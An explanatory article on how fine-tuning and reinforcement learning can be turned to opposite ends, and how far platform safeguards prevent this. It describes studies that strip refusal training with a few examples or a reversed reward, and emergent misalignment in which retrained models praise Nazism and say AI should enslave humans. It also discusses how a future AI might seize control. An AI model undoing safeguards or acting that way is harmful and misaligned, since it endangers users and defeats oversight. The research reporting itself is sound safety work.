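# Can platform safeguards stop fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from being used for opposite ends?

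## How training changes what a model is likely to say, and where safeguards sit

A language model is a program that writes text one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training sets those probabilities. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text. Then they train it again, on much less material, so that it answers questions, stays civil and turns down requests for help with a crime. This second round mainly uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

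Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both make some outputs more likely and others less likely, and whoever runs the training chooses which. A developer can use them to teach a model to refuse requests, and someone else can use them to teach the same model to comply, avoid a politically awkward subject, or manipulate the people who talk to it. An opposite use means using a training method to raise the likelihood of outputs that the model's developers used it to lower, or the reverse. Companies that run or distribute models try to prevent this with platform safeguards, such as screening, monitoring, vetting customers and removing files. How well these safeguards can work depends on how training changes a model and who has the trained model afterward.

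### Probabilities and weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates prediction with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." "Right," "around" and "back" would all fit. Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After millions of sentences, sensible endings have high probabilities and silly ones have low probabilities, but several endings remain possible, which is why the same question can produce different answers. Refusal works the same way. When a model reliably declines a request, declining has become by far the most likely response, but other responses remain possible.

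The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. According to OpenAI, a model keeps no copies of the sentences it trained on; each sentence shifts the weights slightly. So anyone who can change the weights can change the model's behaviour permanently, while someone with only a chat window can influence it for one conversation at most.

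The first round of training, pretraining, costs the most. Developing a leading system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. The later rounds can be much cheaper. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours it spent pretraining the underlying model. That share has since grown at the leading companies, but an outsider who wants to retrain a finished model for the opposite purpose still doesn't have to pay for pretraining.

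### Ways of pushing the probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers word by word. Lambert shows the effect of the later rounds of training by comparing two models' responses to a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from pretraining, names George W. Bush and then keeps going as if completing a web page, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, gives two sentences and stops. Lambert credits supervised fine-tuning with the basic habit of answering questions, and the methods that follow with most of the style.

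Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing answers. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another says that the panic is normal and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. People mark the better answer, and many such marked pairs make up the preference data. Developers use this data to train a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer and gives each answer a score, called the reward. The language model then writes many answers, the second model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a technical survey, describes the goal as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavoured ones.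 Comparisons therefore also show the model what to avoid, whereas supervised fine-tuning only gives it examples to imitate.

The scores can come from software instead of people. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, a version of the method for paying customers, describes a company that wants a model to fill in security questionnaires. An automatic grader checks whether the model chose correctly between "yes", "no" and "needs review", and another model rates the explanation from zero to one. The customer writes the grader and so decides what the training rewards.

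Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, skips the separate scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from the marked pairs. For example, one answer to a question about sleeping better might be a single plain sentence, and the other a page of headings and bullet points. If the plain answer is marked "better" in enough pairs like this, the model becomes more likely to give plain answers. Lambert describes the method as solving the same problem as reinforcement learning from human feedback with fewer components.

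Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, uses these same methods. The example answers politely decline, or the answer that declines is marked "better". If the marks are swapped, the same procedure makes the model more likely to comply. This symmetry has an exact mathematical form.

Lambert has argued that post-training (all training after pretraining) mostly draws out abilities the model already has. He now thinks this is true only of lighter post-training, because the heavy reinforcement learning behind the newest models does more than that. But his earlier view still seems to fit refusal training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, so a model that declines to explain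 something may still contain the explanation.

### Who holds the weights

Users of a hosted model can reach it only through its owner's servers, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the developer of a hosted model monitors its users and their purposes, and can change the model, limit access to it or take it offline at any time, whereas nobody can recall a published file.

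Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The second case is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when they wrote. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but anyone who had downloaded the original could have kept using it.

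The distinction matters more because open-weight models are capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of them less than a year behind the best hosted models on prominent tests. The gap is narrower for hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

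Two kinds of service blur the line between open-weight and hosted models. Many people who use an open-weight model rent access from a cloud company that runs it for them, and that company can monitor and restrict its customers much as the owner of a hosted model can. Fine-tuning services let customers train a hosted model on their own data without receiving its weights. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged, but in a fine-tuning service the customer sends training examples or a grader, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to a changed copy that stays on the company's servers. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Stanford HAI, 2024) argues that such services bring the risks of hosted models close to those of open ones. At the time, six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, offered a fine-tuning service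 or had announced plans to.

OpenAI is now closing its self-serve version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, most inactive ones lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. Customers' existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

### Where a safeguard can sit

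There are seven main places, and the party in control changes from one to the next.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering: removing dangerous material before pretraining | The developer | Mostly still works, though a user can supply what is missing |
| Refusal training | The developer | Comes with the file, but further training can undo it |
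| Screening of customers' training data | The company selling the fine-tuning service | Gone |
| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Works only if the new operator leaves it on |
| Account vetting and monitoring | Whoever runs the model for other people | Gone, unless the user rents from a cloud company that does it |
| Content rules of a hosting site | The site | Can stop further downloads there, but reaches no existing copy |
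| Licence | The developer, with the courts behind it | Still binding in law, with no technical effect |

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute separates safeguards built into the model from those placed around it and from procedures such as customer vetting. Only the first two rows of the table, refusal training and data filtering, are built in. Refusal training makes an answer unlikely, but more training can make it likely again. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from ever learning the answer, so a later trainer has to teach it from scratch. Casper and colleagues therefore consider filtering one of the more promising defences for open-weight models. Some developers also try to train tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights, so that they survive later changes. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough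 data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious.

Filtering has two gaps. Casper and colleagues point out that a model trained without material on biological weapons can still answer questions about them if a user supplies a relevant textbook. Filtering also seems to work much better for whole fields of knowledge than for dispositions, such as toxicity or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Flattering a lonely user or changing the subject when someone asks about a massacre takes no special knowledge, so there is little a developer could filter out to prevent opposite uses of this kind.

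Most of the other safeguards depend on an intermediary between the user and the model. A filter is typically a separate program that inspects the model's inputs and outputs. Developers can publish one alongside an open-weight model, but users can easily switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute still considers filters worth publishing because they catch accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse, and give honest firms something to build into their products. Screening of training data lacks even these benefits when people train a model on their own machines, because they don't submit the data to anyone.

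Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub distribute model files, including modified versions that users upload, and can take down files that break their rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers but a weak one for anyone motivated, who can look for a copy elsewhere. Removal also requires the site to find the offending files and act on them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up, a problem he thinks is more pressing since the chip maker Nvidia bought the company.

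Some models, such as Meta's Llama, come with licences whose restrictive conditions still apply when the model is copied. But to enforce those conditions, someone has to notice the breach, show that the offending model descends from Llama, and find a defendant worth suing. Researchers are working on the second step, with methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights.

### Who would want an opposite use

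The obvious group is adversaries, meaning criminals, terrorists and hostile hackers who want help that the model's developers trained it not to give. They will put in effort, lie on a sign-up form and ignore a licence.

Careless firms want something more innocent, usually a model that does what customers ask more readily. Stanford HAI found that training for this kind of responsiveness can weaken a model's refusals in general, and that harmless-looking training data can do some of the same damage. Such a firm can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without intending to. Vetting and licences can be applied to it because it has a name, a bank account and lawyers. But they may not catch the problem, since a firm that has broken no rule on purpose will pass most checks for bad intent.

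Some private individuals want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss drugs without lecturing them, and others want to hurt someone they know. Few have the skill to retrain a model, but they don't need it if someone else has already retrained one and posted the file. The hosting site's rules therefore matter more for them than for anyone else.

Governments are a fourth group, and they don't fit the scheme well. A government can act as an adversary and try to steal a hosted model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nation-states among the likely thieves, though it cites no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A government can also download an open-weight model like anyone else. But if it has power over a developer, it can more easily tell the developer what to train. The company that would run the safeguards is then the one training the model for the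 opposite end, so its screening and vetting don't prevent it.

A platform safeguard may restrain a firm or a teenager but do nothing to stop a gang or a government ministry. It is therefore more useful to ask which safeguards work on which groups than whether safeguards work in general.

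## The theoretical argument that the same method serves opposite ends

Training needs a rule for which answers count as better. The mathematics doesn't fix that rule, so whoever sets it decides what the trained model does. This is easy to prove for idealised training. It is less clear how far it holds for real models, because a real training run can only use answers that appear during training, and some almost never appear.

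### The target comes from outside the method

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) says that in most reinforcement learning for language models, the labels that mark answers good or bad come from outside the model, perhaps from a paid worker or a checking program. A "good" answer here is just one that was labeled good.

Davis and Recht prove that several popular reinforcement learning algorithms push up the same quantity, the probability that the model gives an answer labelled good. The algorithms differ only in how they rescale it. One raises the probability itself, another roughly its logarithm, and the widely used GRPO something close to the arcsine of its square root. With a flexible enough model and perfect training, they all end up putting all of the probability on the answers labelled good. If the labels are swapped, they all put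 it on the answers originally labelled bad. So a platform couldn't prevent opposite uses by allowing one of these algorithms and banning another.

Davis and Recht have in mind reasoning problems, such as sums, which have a right answer whatever the labeller thinks. But whether a refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a good answer depends on who is judging it.

### The formula and a worked example

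Trainers rarely let a model chase reward without limit. The scoring model is only accurate for answers like those it has seen, and pure reward-chasing can leave a model that gives a single high-scoring answer every time. So trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, which they measure with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This problem has an exact solution. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to check how close their training came to the best possible result, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their training method on it:

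π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

- y is one possible answer to a given question.
- π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave that answer before this round of training. The "ref" stands for reference.
- r(y) is the reward for the answer.
- β (beta) is a positive number that the trainer chooses. A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the model close to where it started.
- π*(y) is the probability of the answer after ideal training.
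- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, divide each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time and complies half the time. The trainer gives refusal a reward of +1 and compliance −1, and sets β to 0.5. Dividing the rewards by β gives 2 and −2, and their exponentials are about 7.39 and 0.135. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 3.69 for refusal and 0.068 for compliance. Refusal makes up 3.69 of the total of 3.76, so the model now refuses 98% of the time. If the trainer reverses the sign of r, so that compliance earns +1 and refusal −1, the two numbers swap and the model refuses 2% of the time.

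Someone who downloads the finished model starts from 98% refusal instead of 50%. If they train with the reversed reward and the same β, the second round exactly cancels the first and refusal returns to 50%. If they halve β, refusal falls to 2%. The developer's choice of β gives no protection, because the next trainer sets their own.

In the formula, therefore, undoing a round of training is exactly as hard as doing it, but in real models undoing it may be easier. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) defines "inverse alignment" as returning a trained model to roughly its earlier behaviour with far less data than the original training took, and calls a model "elastic" if a simple procedure can do this. The formula doesn't include the amount of data, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given model is elastic.

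Swapping all the labels in preference data is equivalent to reversing the sign of the reward, r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards and equals 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). In the example the difference is 2, so a labeller would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Swapping the labels changes that to 12%, which is what the equation gives for a difference of −2. The same equivalence holds for direct preference optimization, which works from the marked pairs without a separate reward.

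Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes nothing, because only the differences between rewards matter. No zero point separates good behaviour from bad, and a reward that ranks compliance above refusal is as mathematically valid as the reverse.

The formula also has no symbol for the trainer's identity or purpose, so a safeguard has to act on one of its quantities or on the process of reaching the optimum. Data filtering lowers π_ref for dangerous answers. Vetting customers and screening their data limit who may choose r. Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make the optimum hard to reach by ordinary training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model sets r and β themselves.

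### Why removing a refusal differs from creating a skill

The formula describes perfect training, and actual training falls short of it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall on a task whose true reward they knew. A significant gap remained after two million practice texts, though more training largely closed it.

A harder limit is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If π_ref(y) is zero, π*(y) is zero too, whatever the reward. Very small probabilities are nearly as limiting. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance and the model writes 10,000 answers, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, every answer gets the same low score and the trainer has nothing to reinforce. With rewards of +1 and −1, a β of about 0.14 would lift that answer from one in a million to an even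 chance, but the model has to produce it during training first.

By contrast, the model that refuses 98% of the time complies in about 180 of 10,000 answers to harmful requests. A trainer who wants compliance therefore has many compliant answers to reward from the start. This is the main reason removing a refusal differs from creating a skill.

Davis and Recht write that training can't make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. An engineer who already has good answers can teach them to the model directly through supervised fine-tuning. So this limit mostly affects people who lack the knowledge themselves, who are also the people a refusal is most likely to hold back.

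Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever does more than amplify abilities a model already has. The evidence that it doesn't comes largely from experiments in which models get many tries at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning do much better on the first try, but the original model often catches up when it gets enough tries, so it could already produce the solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that the training can build abilities the original model lacked, by making simple steps reliable enough to chain into long sequences. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the result depends on how close the task is to what the model can already do.

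In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models to perform two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moved every digit one place to the left, with the first going to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The models learned to do each operation almost perfectly but never saw the two mixed together. Each model then tried 150 mixed problems 64 times each, and none succeeded once in its 9,600 tries. After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Google's Gemma, rose to 48%.

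Gemma was the exception because, according to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries before the training, and those few successes were enough to build on. Qu also trained versions that had learned only one of the two operations, and their success rate stayed at zero in all three models. After training on 300 worked examples of mixed problems, these versions succeeded in one to five tries per thousand, and reinforcement learning then raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%.

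These are toy problems and tiny models, so the exact numbers won't transfer. But Gemma's result is a warning for anyone who tests a model before publishing its weights. If a tester samples thousands of answers and finds nothing dangerous, that shows only that dangerous answers are rare on those questions. Someone who later trains the model may use different questions and more samples, and so find dangerous answers the tester missed.

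A trainer also needs a way to score the answers. Anyone can see whether a model refused, but judging whether a compliant answer is correct may take an expert. A trainer who rewards only willingness will get a model that answers willingly, but its answers may be wrong. Neither problem arises for censorship. Every chat model can already decline a question, so the desired answer is never missing from the samples, and a trainer can do much of the scoring with a list of forbidden words. The argument from symmetry is therefore strongest for censorship and for removing refusals, and weakest for dangerous expertise that the model never had.

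### Rewards that ran backwards

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward. They were training a version of GPT-2, small by today's standards, to continue passages of fiction in a "positive and happy" way. Paid workers picked the best of four continuations and were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A scoring model learned from their choices.

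A code cleanup then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural English. In the formula, r was negative and β still positive. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

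The reversed reward trained the model to produce whatever the labellers had marked lowest, rather than simply making its happy stories sad. Flipping the sign turns a careful record of what a model should avoid, such as a company's refusal training data, into a record of what it should produce. Only someone with full control of the training code could have introduced the bug, though.

In a 2022 paper, the drug-design company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported deliberately reversing a sign in its software so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company had been invited to tell an arms-control conference in Switzerland how this kind of software could do harm, which its staff had never considered before. Within hours of the change, the software had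 generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic.

Nobody made any of the predicted molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, concludes that the exercise showed how easy the redirection was and how much the search turned up, but not whether any particular molecule is as toxic as predicted. Turning a predicted molecule into a weapon takes chemicals, equipment and skill, which changing a sign in the software's objective doesn't provide. The redirection was so easy because the software already contained a good model of toxicity, which it needed to avoid toxic molecules. The paper's recommendations include letting outsiders use such models through a controlled interface, with code and data available on request. This is a platform safeguard, and it makes sense here because the danger came from being able to edit the objective.

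A language model can also become more harmful without anyone reversing a sign. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic models trained by reinforcement learning on different targets. The researchers sampled 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked hostile prompts and had another model rate their harm from 0 to 4. The model trained on helpfulness alone became more harmful as training went on, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness became less so. Bai and colleagues caution that the scale may be poorly calibrated, but the direction of the changes fits the theory. Leaving harmlessness out of the target was enough to make a model more harmful, even though nobody had set out to train a harmful one.

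Bai and colleagues introduced a method in which a model judges answers against a short list of written principles, the "constitution", replacing the human labels for harmlessness. They write that the method has a dual use because it lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, which also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems." Part of the method is especially accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning software. They also worry that with fewer people labelling answers, fewer people see what a model is doing before its release.

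### A toolkit for censors

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are the main tools of alignment, which a standard definition describes as making AI behave in line with "human intentions and values". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, start from this definition and ask whose intentions and values it means, since it applies equally well to those of a ministry of information. They argue that the methods serve any purpose and that alignment researchers have been unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. In their view, a technique that keeps a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also keep it from discussing a historical event.

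They are concerned with censorship, which makes information unavailable, and manipulation, which distorts users' beliefs without their noticing. They admit that the boundary of misuse is contested, since societies disagree about where free speech ends, so they consider only cases that would count as misuse almost anywhere. These are cases where training violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

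A censor could filter the pretraining data, alter the model in post-training, or add run-time controls. Run-time controls leave the weights unchanged and rely on hidden instructions to the model or separate programs that block answers.

| | Pretraining filters | Post-training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The weights | The running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
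| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Methods that change a model more deeply also take more work, and filtering goes deepest. A company can rewrite a model's hidden instructions in minutes, but this leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the instructions. Post-training does change the weights, but Ball and Hackemann still consider it fairly shallow because further training can remove it.

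Filtering may suit censors better than safety teams. Casper and colleagues found that it works best on bodies of knowledge and much less well on dispositions. A censor may want to remove knowledge of a massacre or a banned political movement, while a safety team may want to remove a disposition, such as willingness to help a fraudster.

The access row matters most for platform safeguards. Ball and Hackemann focus on governments and the companies that build the models, and mostly set aside people who fine-tune someone else's model, who have fewer resources and less reach. A builder already has all three kinds of access, so controls on outsiders don't restrain it. If the weights are public, outsiders can act as a check on the builder by retraining the model to remove political refusals, but criminals can use the same retraining to remove safety refusals.

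The word "toolkit" is the weak spot in the paper. Ball and Hackemann give cases of censors and owners using the methods, chiefly Chinese rules for chatbots and changes to Elon Musk's Grok, and argue that each advance in alignment is also an advance for the censor. But they don't estimate how large that advance is, and keyword filters, an old technology, already do a good part of a censor's work. The argument is more convincing for manipulation, which requires biasing fluent answers on thousands of subjects without users noticing, something a keyword filter can't do. It is also convincing for methods like Constitutional AI, where changing a model's values can begin with editing a page of principles instead of collecting a new set of human judgements.

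### Better alignment, easier misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) extends the argument to hypothetical future systems that outdo people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. If such a system has goals its designers didn't intend, it might seize control from humanity. Alignment is supposed to prevent that, but a system that reliably does what its operators want gives them enormous power, including those with bad aims. Misuse even depends on some alignment, because a would-be dictator can't carry out a plan over many months with a system that keeps deviating from it.

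They don't think the conflict is inevitable. A system is always aligned with some group, and if that group includes everyone whose interests matter, there is nobody outside it for the system to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power itself, but not enough to be much help to someone else trying to seize it. They also argue that a system whose goals keep changing to match whatever we want next is more useful to a tyrant than one whose goals match ours today.

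The ways around this argument look limited in practice, because whoever the original trainers meant the model to serve, somebody else can use the same techniques to overwrite their work. Who can do this depends on their access to the model. Anyone with a chat window can try adversarial prompts. Retraining on human feedback requires at least a fine-tuning service. Directly editing a model's internal representations requires the weights, which only the designers or someone who stole them would have if the model is hosted. If the weights are published, everyone can use all three methods.

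Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point to a problem for tamper resistance. Safety researchers often want a system to be correctable, so that people can fix mistakes in its goals. But if its makers can correct it, so can whoever takes their place. If nobody can redirect the system, this risk goes away, but a mistake in its original goals may be permanent. A safeguard that could distinguish legitimate corrections from illegitimate ones would solve the problem. The formula doesn't make that distinction, so it would have to come from outside the training method, for instance from control over who can access the weights.

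How much of this applies to present models is debatable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that the same tradeoff might exist today with lower stakes, but they call their conclusion speculative, partly because they examined only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly. Making a model more helpful and honest makes it more useful to criminals, while harmlessness training has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the net effect for a system like the one they describe. Their practical advice doesn't depend on it, because the measures they favour should reduce both dangers. These include outside risk assessments before release, checks on customers' identities and legal liability for harm. Several are platform safeguards or rules that would require such safeguards.

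### Objections

Ball and Hackemann discuss the objection that censors have other tools. A government that dislikes what foreign chatbots write can ban them without any alignment research, as China has done, and that limits how much the research can be blamed for censorship. But people still want a chatbot after a ban, and a government that wants the permitted one to repeat its official position has to get somebody to train it or control what it may write. The ban makes that training more valuable, since users have nothing to compare the answers with.

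Another reply is that law restrains abuse. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict manipulation and require companies to report on how their systems work, and independent courts can enforce constitutional rights. Ball and Hackemann accept this for countries with strong courts and a government that is willing and technically able to check compliance, including by foreign models, but doubt it elsewhere. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a chatbot to take its side, but it might partly protect a private owner who chose to slant one. Where the state itself censors, it uses the law to do so.

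For these cases, Ball and Hackemann want tests that can detect censorship and political bias from a model's answers alone, without its maker's cooperation, and enough competing models that users can switch. The tests would make an opposite use easier to notice and the competition would make it easier to escape, but neither would prevent it.

Some people would go further and stop alignment research altogether. Ball and Hackemann set out a libertarian case for this: adults should decide for themselves what to read, and nobody asks Microsoft to inspect every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, prompts that get around a model's refusals help protect freedom, as do the private networks people in repressive countries use to get past internet censorship.

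They reject a halt because they think it would do more harm than the misuse it prevented. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, and the help that criminals and terrorists could get from a model without safeguards. They also expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision. Alignment and censorship can also use the same methods, and a halt would stop work on safeguards without taking those methods away from a censor who already has them. Ziegler and colleagues released code for reward training in 2019, and direct preference optimization has been public since 2023.

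## Experiments that retrain safety-trained models

The formula for ideal training doesn't include how much data and money it takes to undo refusal training, which researchers have been measuring since 2023. They take a model that has had refusal training, train it further, and send it a list of harmful requests. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of those requests that the model answers. Another language model usually grades the responses because there are too many for people to read, and the rate can depend on which grader is used.

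### Ten examples for less than twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained the hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and a small chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They tested both on 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' rules prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers rated 5. This measure is stricter than the attack success rate, since a vague or half-useful answer may count as compliance without earning a 5.

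| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content, written to weaken refusals | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A public set of ordinary questions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second public set of the same kind | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

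The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each set.

Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make the models in the study safe, so these models come close to being what *Language Models Resist Alignment* calls elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behavior when trained further. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

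The ten examples in the third row are a problem for screening customers' data, because none of the tools the researchers tried flagged them. The last two rows matter more for careless firms. Both public datasets were popular with developers and contained nothing meant to do harm, yet after one pass through either, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to about a quarter or a third of the requests, depending on the dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its refusal training as it learns new material, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. Safety was consistently weaker in some categories, including malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

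These results are from 2023, and the models are now very old. The researchers told OpenAI their findings before publishing, and the company has since changed its service. The Llama 2 result is more lasting because open-weight models have no service to change.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and unstable measurements

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to study this accidental damage in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, but found that they first had to examine how they measured it. At Canada's National Research Council, they trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the same two kinds of ordinary data. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 versions of the models and tested them on 440 unsafe requests.

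Compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, two training runs with the same model, data and settings produced versions that complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Even a single finished model scored differently when retested. If a company trained one version with a new safeguard and one without, a nine-point improvement might therefore reflect only the difference in seeds. Many papers in this field report a single run.

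Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model write its own answers to the training questions, then trained it on those answers. Compliance rose only slightly, so the damage seems to come much more from new content or a new style of answer than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the pretrained versions, which lack Meta's and Mistral's later chat training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

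Fraser and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini, a hosted model, through OpenAI's service, and it became safer on average. The training log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the company enabled the model. This result differs greatly from the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo two years earlier, and it suggests that the company running the training can prevent much of the accidental damage. They couldn't tell how, because the service doesn't show what happens during training. Although safer on average, the retrained model also produced a few abusive answers of a kind they hadn't seen from the original.

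### When training on bad code changes everything else

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on one narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws and no warning about them. Then they asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20% of its answers, it did things like praising Nazi ideology, giving dangerous advice or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

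The researchers first reported this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in February 2025. It differs from removing refusals. Their misaligned models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones, while models they had trained to stop refusing mostly complied with harmful requests but answered innocent ones harmlessly. An attack success rate can therefore miss emergent misalignment entirely.

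Two comparisons suggest why training on flawed code can make a model misbehave more broadly. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same flawed code when the requests explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. A malicious assistant would quietly give users code that endangers them, so training a model to do this may strengthen malicious behaviour in general. Consistent with this explanation, researchers at OpenAI later found internal features of a model that correspond to a "toxic persona" and become stronger during this kind of training.

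How often this would happen to a real firm is much less certain. A company's code archive will contain flaws, but mostly among a lot of acceptable code, and Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this dilution can hide the problem. They retrained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers laid out like code, the rate was 25%, and it was 22% even when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code.

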